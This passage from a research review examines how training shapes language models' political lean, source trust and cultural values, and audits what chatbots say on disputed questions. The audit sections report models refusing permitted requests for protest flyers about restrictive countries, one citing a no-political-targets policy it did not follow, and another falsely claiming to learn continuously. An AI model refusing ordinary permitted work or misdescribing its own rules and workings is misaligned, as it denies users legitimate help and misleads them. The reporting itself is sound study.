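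Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, usually by a wider margin in larger models. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left. The largest leaned furthest, but the three also differed in their training data.

The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimate that the truth-trained models scored right-leaning statements 0.23 points lower than left-leaning ones on labour unions, 0.11 lower on renewable energy and 0.07 lower on climate change, but 0.03 points higher on taxation and 0.15 higher on the death penalty. The models trained on human preferences also scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation.

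### What the checks ruled out

The researchers removed political content from the truthfulness datasets before training, because the models might otherwise have picked up political opinions from it. To find this content, they searched for political keywords and read the matches, which made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. SciQ, for example, had 35 examples about climate change. The 11 of 12 result comes from the cleaned data.

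The models might also have learned style. If both false statements and right-leaning ones used "not" more often, a model could score the right-leaning ones lower for their wording alone. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only single words and runs of two or three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, its political lean was similar to that of the larger models, so style may well explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to the larger models' results. A model this simple would miss subtler features of style, such as an academic tone.

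Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause. Whether developers can change a model's values and its trust in sources independently depends on which of the remaining explanations is correct.

### Why truth-trained models might lean left

The facts may favour one side on some topics. A model that became better at recognising truth would then give that side higher scores even if its values hadn't changed. This wouldn't be evidence against practical separation, but an accurate system might not look politically balanced. The pattern across topics doesn't fit this explanation very well. Climate change is an obvious topic on which to expect a lean caused by facts, yet the lean there was less than a third of the lean on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about whose interests should count. Facts also can't settle the question of who should be allowed to marry.

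Another possibility is that the models learned to associate factual statements with left-leaning views during pretraining. If the web pages that state well-established facts also tend to express left-leaning views, training a model to favour one may lead it to favour the other. Practical separation would fail for this training method, because developers who wanted only a more truthful model would also change its politics. They might fix this by changing the pretraining text.

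*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers sampled about 175,000 documents from the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain the Pythia models, and had language models classify them. About 4.5% leaned left and 1.7% leaned right, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets the researchers examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88).

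Ceron and colleagues found this correlation in most of the pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that such models lean right. The correlation also can't show that the documents caused the stances. Even if the Pile made Pythia lean left, that wouldn't explain why the lean emerges after training on science questions. For the training to have that effect, the model would need to have associated left-leaning statements with true ones, which nobody has shown directly.

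The statement pairs may also be uneven, since a language model wrote both sides. The researchers had a small model, Gemma 2B, classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. One right-leaning statement defended parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values, in language more typical of the left. If such differences produced the lean, the experiment is weak evidence about whether truthfulness and political lean can be separated in practice. But the differences would have to have had the opposite effect on taxation and the death penalty, where the lean was to the right.

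*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models are bound to lean left. If so, better data wouldn't remove the lean. The taxation result fits this view poorly, because it also appeared in models trained on ordinary human preferences.

Later work supports the link between model size and left-leaning views. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, put questions from a German voting-advice tool to finished chatbots and found that the larger ones leaned further left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for seven models in 14 languages. But neither study trained models for truthfulness, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the truthfulness training with newer models or with statements written by people.

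### From a reward model to a chatbot

A reward model's lean doesn't necessarily carry over to the chatbot that developers train with it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined an open reward model called Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in 181 countries as answers and compared Starling's scores. On average, Starling ranked 99.4% of other countries below the United States. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking closely matched that of American adults (correlation 0.93).

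The chatbot trained with this reward model didn't show these preferences, and its ranking of countries stayed close to that of the pretrained model it came from. Ryan and colleagues concluded that a reward model has little influence on a chatbot's answers about subjects that don't come up in preference training. The political lean that Fulay's team measured might therefore affect a chatbot only if its preference training included political questions.

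Their main study followed nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families through successive stages of training. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before fine-tuning, the models were about equally bad at all three dialects, guessing right about 5% to 8% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning of one Mistral model raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.

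The training also changed whose opinions the models' answers resembled. Ryan's team used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans'. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. All the training methods moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

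Training thus made the models more useful to every group of speakers while bringing their opinions closer to one country's. This doesn't show that the gain in usefulness and the shift in opinions are inseparable, because the researchers compared models that others had released and couldn't change one part of the training at a time. Their results for other languages suggest that small choices about data matter a great deal. About 13% of the fine-tuning data for the model Tülu 2 was not in English, apparently by accident, and the model improved in most of the nine languages tested. In Bengali, which had only 71 examples, it got worse at one of the two tasks.

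These experiments are partly dated, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters, most of them 7 billion or fewer, and developers have since changed their training methods.

### Whose word a model accepts

Political opinions are only an indirect sign of which sources a model trusts. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) measured trust more directly. They gave models claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, each with an invented profile of the person who had posted it. The same person might be a line cook in one version and an accountant in another. They then compared how likely each model was to call the claim false before and after the training that follows pretraining.

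The researchers tested six families of models on 1,792 claims. After training with an open recipe called Tülu 3, models became more likely to doubt people with lower-status jobs. The change was less than one percentage point, but it was larger than the changes for irrelevant details such as star signs. They found no such effect from Meta's own training, although one of the Tülu models and Meta's model started from the same pretrained Llama. Every family also became better at telling true claims from false ones, so accuracy improved with the new bias under Tülu 3 and without it under Meta's training.

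AlDahoul and Zaki also examined the internal activity of OLMo 2, one of the affected models. They could read the poster's job from it almost perfectly at every stage of training, so training hadn't made the model more sensitive to jobs. Instead, it had changed how that information affected the model's answers. When the researchers artificially added a pattern of activity associated with lower-status jobs, the pretrained model's answers shifted towards "true", but after supervised fine-tuning they shifted towards "false". The researchers confirmed this reversal on 400 new claims, with predictions fixed in advance.

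The effect on the model's final verdicts was even smaller. The pretrained model had been slightly lenient towards lower-status posters, and training mostly removed that leniency. None of seven commercial models treated lower-status posters with more doubt than higher-status ones.

A general training recipe can therefore change how much a model trusts different people, even when it isn't meant to. This is a small failure of practical separation, but the other recipes suggest that developers can avoid it. The experiment doesn't show whether a change in values caused the change in trust, because the Tülu 3 recipe changes many things about a model at once.

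Naming a speaker's party can also affect a model's judgement, without any further training. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that naming the party raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on Democrats' claims from 48% to 74% and lowered its accuracy on Republicans' claims from 60% to 57%.

### Changing values and checking facts

Few researchers have tested practical separation directly by changing a model's values and then checking its factual answers. The closest experiments measure general knowledge in subjects such as chemistry, not the facts that communities dispute.

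In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family and religion. They trained a separate version for each of ten cultures and tested each one on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The score of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 45.4 out of 100 to an average of 42.8 after training on the survey in English, and to 41.6 after training on translations.

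The researchers call this interference with factual knowledge, but the values themselves may not have caused it. The pretrained model scored 35.1 before the survey training. Afterwards, it scored from 19.7 with Turkish values to 48.7 with Bangladeshi values, and only 23.0 with American values. It would be surprising if a country's views on family and religion affected a model's knowledge of chemistry this much. Training may instead have disrupted how the model answers exam questions. The study also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of material unrelated to values.

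Badly formatted answers explain some of the worst scores. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained models only on descriptions and stories about social norms, Llama's score fell to 19.6 and Gemma's to 8.1. However, 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were invalid, and the scoring program counted every invalid answer as "A". After training on the survey alone, the models gave no invalid answers, so formatting can't explain the smaller drop in their scores.

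Adding material sometimes raised the scores. After training on the survey, the stories and Wikipedia articles about each culture, Llama scored 52.6, well above its score before any of this training. Gemma scored 64.9, compared with 45.3 after the survey alone. A third model, Qwen, scored about 67 or 68 in both cases. These results are hard to interpret as a test of separating values from knowledge, because Wikipedia supplies facts as well as descriptions of values.

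Researchers can also change a model's values without retraining it by using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) used this method to move three small models towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. It measured the models' values with dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

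The researchers couldn't change one kind of value alone. Moving a model from traditional towards secular values also moved it along a second scale, which runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The two scales are also correlated among people. General task performance was largely unaffected, so values in these models were more closely tied to each other than to the skills tested.

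*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. The researchers steered models along categories of moral concern and tested them on 2,000 MMLU questions. The models kept their general abilities within the main range of steering strengths. The researchers also tried stronger steering to find where those abilities began to decline.

These results give some support to practical separation, since researchers can apparently change a model's values while leaving most of its exam knowledge intact. But exam questions have agreed answers, and a model could answer chemistry questions as well as before while becoming more likely to favor the fishers' account over the government survey, or the reverse.

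Researchers already have most of what they need for a better test. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* and *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) both describe ways to steer a model's politics. *IDEEA* (2026) introduces another steering method and tests it separately on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and on political lean, using the statement pairs from Fulay's team. A researcher could steer a model to the left or right, then test it on TruthfulQA and on the conflicting statements that Schuster and colleagues used to find out which sources models believe. For comparison, the researcher would also need to steer the model just as strongly in a direction unrelated to politics.

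## Audits of whose account chatbots give on disputed questions

In an audit, researchers study a system without changing it, whereas the training experiments changed a model and measured the effect. Auditors usually send the system many prompts that differ in one respect, such as the language or the country named, and compare the answers. Some auditors instead examine part of the training process, such as the text developers collect or the filters they apply to it. Auditors can study commercial chatbots that they cannot retrain, so audits provide the most direct evidence of what these systems tell people.

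### Four ways for answers to differ

Suppose that two countries claim an island in the invented fishers' bay, and a chatbot gives different answers about it in the two countries' languages. The answers could differ in four ways:

- Fact: one answer says that the first country runs the island's only harbour, and the other says that the second country does. At least one of them is wrong.
- Selection: both answers are true, but one mentions an old treaty and the other mentions who lives on the island now.
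- Refusal: the chatbot answers in one language and declines to answer in the other.
- Judgement: both answers give the same facts but disagree about which country ought to have the island.

Two communities with different values may want a chatbot to give them different judgements, but contradictory factual claims can't both be true. A chatbot's choice of which facts to include is harder to assess, because it can mislead people without saying anything false. Many answers also combine two or more of fact, judgement and selection. For example, "They stole the island" is both a claim about what happened and a judgement of it.

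### Which country's rules and whose news

A person's right to unemployment pay depends on the country they live in, but users often don't tell a chatbot which country that is. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested how chatbots answer without that information. They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, labour law, healthcare and similar subjects, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every clue about the country. They gave the prompts in English and Chinese to four American and three Chinese models, under three sets of instructions, and collected 2,520 answers.

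With no extra instructions, the American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese answers. For the Chinese models, the figures were 16% and 62%. Most of the other answers compared several countries or described general principles. When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English answers used US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers used Chinese rules. All seven models showed the same pattern.

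The answers differ in which country's rules they describe. Each may describe those rules correctly, but it becomes factually wrong when applied to a user who lives somewhere else. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants who had to correct AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, so assuming that a user does will often be right, but it will be wrong for many immigrants and international students. The audit used bare phrases rather than realistic questions, and one person labelled all the answers, although a second person agreed with 83% of the labels in a sample of 150.

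Wang and Suresh recommend that the chatbot ask where the user lives or state which country its answer covers. Neither requires settling a dispute about power, because the question has a definite answer once the country is known.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compares how often AI systems cite news outlets with how much traffic the outlets get. The researchers analysed 2,961 citations from 16 countries, all in answers to questions in the national language. State-controlled outlets got 1.01 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with the same traffic got 0.61 times their share. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations when the researchers asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English.

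Relative to traffic, the systems cited commercial outlets too seldom rather than state-controlled outlets too often, so these numbers don't show that the systems trust governments more. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that state-owned outlets often don't charge readers. If a search program can open a ministry's newspaper but not its commercial rival, the chatbot will cite the ministry's newspaper even if no developer prefers it.

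Models also learn from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million articles from outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Such articles make up a substantial share of all web data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. The articles in one language may come from more than one government, because some outlets write for readers abroad. A developer might collect text in a community's language to include its knowledge, but much of that text may present a government's account instead of the community's own.

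### What filters remove

Developers also select text by filtering it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use before pretraining and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. One filter is a list of slurs, another is a list of sexual words, and the other two are trained classifiers. The researchers ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

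Among 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrails flagged 38% to 68% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% to 44% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The same four systems also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 30% of the sentences about women and 19% of those about men. The list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, apparently because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

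These percentages cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, so a filter wouldn't necessarily remove 77% of what the web says about transgender people. Pornography that names these groups may also explain part of the gap. But a word list can't distinguish pornography from a sex educator's website, so it is likely to remove both.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One classifier had flagged a sentence about how warts are examined, which a student wanted to keep because people with warts might need the information. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages don't apply to all flagged text. Two students from one research team also can't represent the groups the sentences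 describe, and the students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

Stranisci and colleagues describe their results as epistemic erasure. However, their audit covers sentences that mention a group, and many of those will be by outsiders. The audit is therefore better evidence about what text about transgender people models are trained on than about whether models learn what transgender people know. The researchers also didn't train models with and without the flagged text, so they couldn't measure whether the filters change a chatbot's answers.

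### Whom chatbots will criticise

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board's audit of refusals, tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is a body of experts that makes binding decisions about content on Meta's platforms. Its funding comes from a trust that Meta paid for, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

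The researchers compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

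The researchers made seven requests about each target. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for yes-or-no opinions: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. They made every request five times in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address, and received 13,524 answers.

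The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives separate rates for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
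| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

(The names are the Board's shorthand. "Claude Sonnet 4", for example, was version 4.5.)

The models refused the other requests at nearly the same rates in both groups. They declined 41% of the requests for opinions and more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

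Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro said it couldn't produce content that broke Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. Others cited general policies that the models didn't follow. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president, it said it couldn't target any political figure, whatever their country. But it made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

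The Board worries that chatbots are extending restrictive laws to people in free countries. An Australian in Brisbane may legally hand out a flyer about the Thai king, but several of these models would often have refused to write it. A more sympathetic explanation is that a developer may have trained a model not to endanger its users, and a protest flyer is much more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. The model would then be applying one value everywhere and refusing more often where the danger is greater. Its mistake would be to assume that the user might be in danger when the prompt didn't include the user's location.

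Taiwan fits neither explanation well. The Board counts it as permissive, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten, above that of at least one restrictive place, possibly Turkey. China claims Taiwan, so the models may have learned to treat the whole subject as sensitive. Anthropic's models had the largest gap in refusal rates between Taiwan and the other permissive places.

The researchers tested the underlying models rather than the chat apps most people use, and switched off the cloud providers' additional filters. When they had asked for criticism of a target, they also counted praise or a neutral answer as a refusal. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but because the study covers only ten places, the data are consistent with anything from 2.8 to 27 times.

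### Whether a government deserves support

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there weren't good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones.

The risks of protesting may explain this apparent contradiction. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in a restrictive place, 57% mentioned risk in the explanation, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about the permissive places. "Are there good reasons to join the protest?" can mean "Is the cause just?" or "Is it wise for me to go?" A model might answer no to the second while disapproving of the government, so the Board can't treat every "no" as approval of the government.

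Some individual models had much clearer preferences. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of the opinions it gave about them, while Grok 4 Fast was favourable in only 2% of its 60. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to China in 84% of its 56 opinions about that country and to Turkey in 2% of its 56, so it was not simply deferring to governments. These samples are small, and a few models that rarely refused strongly influenced the overall results.

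Counting only refusals can mislead an auditor about a model's politics. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials with models that handle images as well as text. The models' framing matched the Chinese state's in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, but the models refused slightly less often in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals might have concluded that they were more open in Chinese.

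### Text that governments script

Waight and colleagues investigated where such differences between languages come from. They took about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text.

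More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most copies had spread elsewhere on the web.

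A model could give an official script more weight because it is repeated often, without any developer deciding to trust the government. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh its source's low standing, and copies of an official script also hide where it came from. The machine-learning researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré, quoted in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), suggested that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

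The companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had seen such text. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as they completed from ordinary Chinese web text.

The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and translated the answers into one language. Nine assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, picked the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, so Chinese prompts don't seem to make the model more positive in general. The pattern also appeared with questions real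 users had asked.

To see whether this happened elsewhere, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answers in its own language were more favourable than those in English. Where the press was freest, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. The result was the same when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison.

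All the models in the published paper are now obsolete, but *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, in Good Authority, reports similar results from GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Messing, one of the paper's authors, gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers for the newer models. He also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages. Comparing languages would understate this lean because it measures only the gap between the two answers.

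### Why the cause is hard to find

Several causes could produce the same answer. A chatbot might praise a government because of its training text, because the people who rated its answers approved of such praise, because its developer values deference to authority, or because the company is following a policy or a government's demand. An auditor usually sees only the answer. Both the Oversight Board and Wang and Suresh say their audits can't identify the cause. The chatbot's own explanation doesn't reliably identify it either, since such explanations often have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

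As with the two parents who refused the same treatment, an auditor who gets "I can't help with that" from two models can't tell from the reply alone whether each refusal depends on a belief or a value. One model may refuse to write a flyer because it predicts that the flyer will cause a great deal of harm, and the other because its values rule out risking even a little.

Comparing models and languages can suggest whether a chatbot's behavior comes from its training text or from its company's later choices. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Companies train their models on overlapping web text, so if that text alone caused refusals, these two models should have refused sometimes. Their results suggest that the companies' later choices matter. A difference between languages within one model points to training text instead, because a company would need a reason to apply different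 policies to the same question in Chinese and English. In the audit of image-and-text models, Chinese prompts increased state-aligned framing by a similar amount whichever country the model came from, which also makes training text a likely cause. But differences between languages could also come from hidden instructions that a company adds for users of one language, or from imperfect translation of the prompts.

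Researchers learn more when they can inspect the system's parts. Stranisci and colleagues could see that one filter was a list of sexual words, so they knew why it flagged a sentence. They also found that Llama Guard, whose categories come from Meta's usage policy, agreed with the other two guardrails much less than those two agreed with each other. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property. Meta's policy probably explains why Llama Guard differed from the other two guardrails.

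Waight and colleagues added an experiment to their audits. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model, on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

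The experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause such answers, although the researchers caution that recently added text influences a model more than the same text would in ordinary training. The experiment is also relevant to practical separation, because changing a model's sources changed how it judged a government. It doesn't show that new facts alone would have this effect, since official scripts contain praise as well as facts.

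Even if training text explains the answers, an auditor may not know whose account the text contains. A favourable answer in Vietnamese could reflect what people in Vietnam think of their government or what they are allowed to publish. The chatbot is close to its users' values in the first case, but in the second its answer reflects censorship rather than agreement. Waight and colleagues favour state control as the explanation because it fits all six of their studies, but they say no single study proves it. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

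A company could hide the difference between languages by translating every question into English before answering it. Waight and colleagues note that this would not fix the underlying cause. Everyone would then receive an account based mainly on English text, which has its own omissions.

### When one side is right

Most of these audits measure which side an answer favours, not whether it is accurate. A chatbot isn't biased for agreeing with the side that the evidence supports.

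The Associated Press reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China generally isn't considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines "democracy". Every answer depends on a definition, but under the usual one, voters must be able to remove their government in competitive elections. China's voters can't, so the English answer is better supported, and an audit would be wrong to treat the two answers as equally partisan.

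Sometimes the favourable answer is the accurate one. Hundreds of millions of people in China have escaped poverty since the late 1970s, and a chatbot that says so isn't repeating propaganda just because the government says it too. It is harder to determine how much credit the Communist Party deserves for causing this. Whether the improvement justifies one-party rule is a value judgement, and informed people may disagree about it. The assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers judged only which was more favourable, so an answer could be rated more favourable for including an accurate fact about poverty or for making excuses for censorship.

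The same distinction applies to refusals. Thailand forbids insults to its king, so a chatbot that warns a user about this is giving correct and possibly useful information. But that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should enforce the law against someone in Australia.

Auditors looking for bias in facts have to compare answers with the evidence as well as with each other. They can check answers about tax rules against the law. For the cod in the invented bay, they would need a reliable estimate of the chance of collapse, but the scientists and the fishers disagree about that estimate. If the ministry's figure of 30% is right, a chatbot that gives it in every language will be accurate, but the fishers may reasonably suspect it of favoring the ministry until they can check the figure.

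## Surveys and deliberations that ask communities what they want

An audit can show what a chatbot tells people, but not whether they want those answers. Several research teams have asked people directly what they want, and one has trained a model on the replies. In the invented fishing community, a team could ask how bad a collapse would be, how likely it is, or whose figures the chatbot should use. If it asked only the first question, it would learn the community's values, but the chatbot's facts would still come from what the model had already learned.

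### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family.

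The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other does, it is 0.60. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 because this gave them 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution had. They merged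 similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles.

The public's version and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Anthropic's version had several principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. The researchers' starting statements included one on respecting non-Western perspectives and another on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, but neither is among the public's 75 principles. Writers such as Varshney, who want alignment to make room for knowledge that colonialism excluded, can't assume that the public will vote for it.

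The researchers had asked for rules of behaviour, but many of the rules they got are about evidence. Under these rules, the model should stick to facts over opinion, avoid claims it isn't confident about, and encourage users to look at other sources. Like the Swiss charter's rules on evidence, these principles don't specify which sources to trust. Some of them also conflict. One favours answers that acknowledge more than one correct answer, which suggests giving both estimates of the risk to the cod. Another favours the answer most grounded in facts, which suggests giving only the better-supported estimate. The researchers left the model to handle such conflicts.

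They also removed a request that the AI keep up with current events, because new principles can't give a model new information. The public could therefore influence how the model treated evidence, but not what evidence it had.

### What unchanged test scores can show

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the pretraining text and the random seeds. The public model scored 72.3% on the MMLU exam and the Anthropic model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. But the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and its bias was lower by a comparatively large amount for disability.

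This is some of the best evidence for practical separation, because the exam results stayed the same when the principles changed. The comparison is also better controlled than the experiments in which Adilazuarda and colleagues trained models on survey answers, because only the constitution differed.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its new principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. If the training changed the model only slightly, that would explain why its knowledge survived. The bias test also measures more than values. It gives the model a question without enough information to answer it, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. A model could improve by giving more weight to fairness or by guessing less often.

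The two models' answers also differed in ways that an exam would not measure. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model said no and explained the evidence, while the other model said it had no view on controversial claims. On climate change, both models declined to judge, but the public model added that scientists overwhelmingly agree it is real and caused by humans. Both models were pretrained on the same text, so they probably had much the same information about the moon and the climate. The new principles changed which claims the model asserted and whose conclusions it reported.

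When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model correctly replied that its knowledge doesn't change with new experiences. The public's constitution favours answers that show learning from mistakes, and this principle about good character seems to have led to a misleading claim about how the model works. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples show that such effects happen but not how often.

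The public model also matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer opinion polls the way they do.

### What four marginalised groups asked for

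For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked with far fewer people and spent longer with each. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from four historically marginalised groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants discussed short conversations between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers had picked because it was unclear whether the chatbot had behaved acceptably. The researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules but did not train a model on them. Outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

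In one conversation, the chatbot said that African Americans are underrepresented in technology because they have less access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct" and added that state administrations don't provide the same services to Black schools. Standpoint theorists expect this kind of factual correction from people who live with a problem. Such discussions produced rules that the chatbot should put complex issues in context, but a model could adopt a rule like that without having any information about the schools.

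This project came closer than Huang's to the question of which sources a chatbot should trust. All four groups wanted the chatbot to support its factual statements with reliable citations, data or links, and some rules call for it to explain what authority its sources have. Another rule is that it should give several perspectives on social and political issues but make clear when one has a much stronger factual basis. The rules don't specify which sources count as reliable.

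Bergman and colleagues sorted the community rules into categories and compared them with three sets written by developers. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the community rules, against 4% of the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot and none of those for Claude or Llama 2. Factual accuracy accounted for 11%, against 2% to 8% in the developers' sets. The developers put much more emphasis on avoiding harm. The sets are small, so the 11% represents five rules and Sparrow's 8% represents two.

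The researchers suggest, as conjecture, that people whose accounts others often dismiss may be especially anxious that a chatbot not dismiss them too. The cross-section of Americans in Huang's study also stressed objectivity and facts, so a history of marginalisation may not be the explanation.

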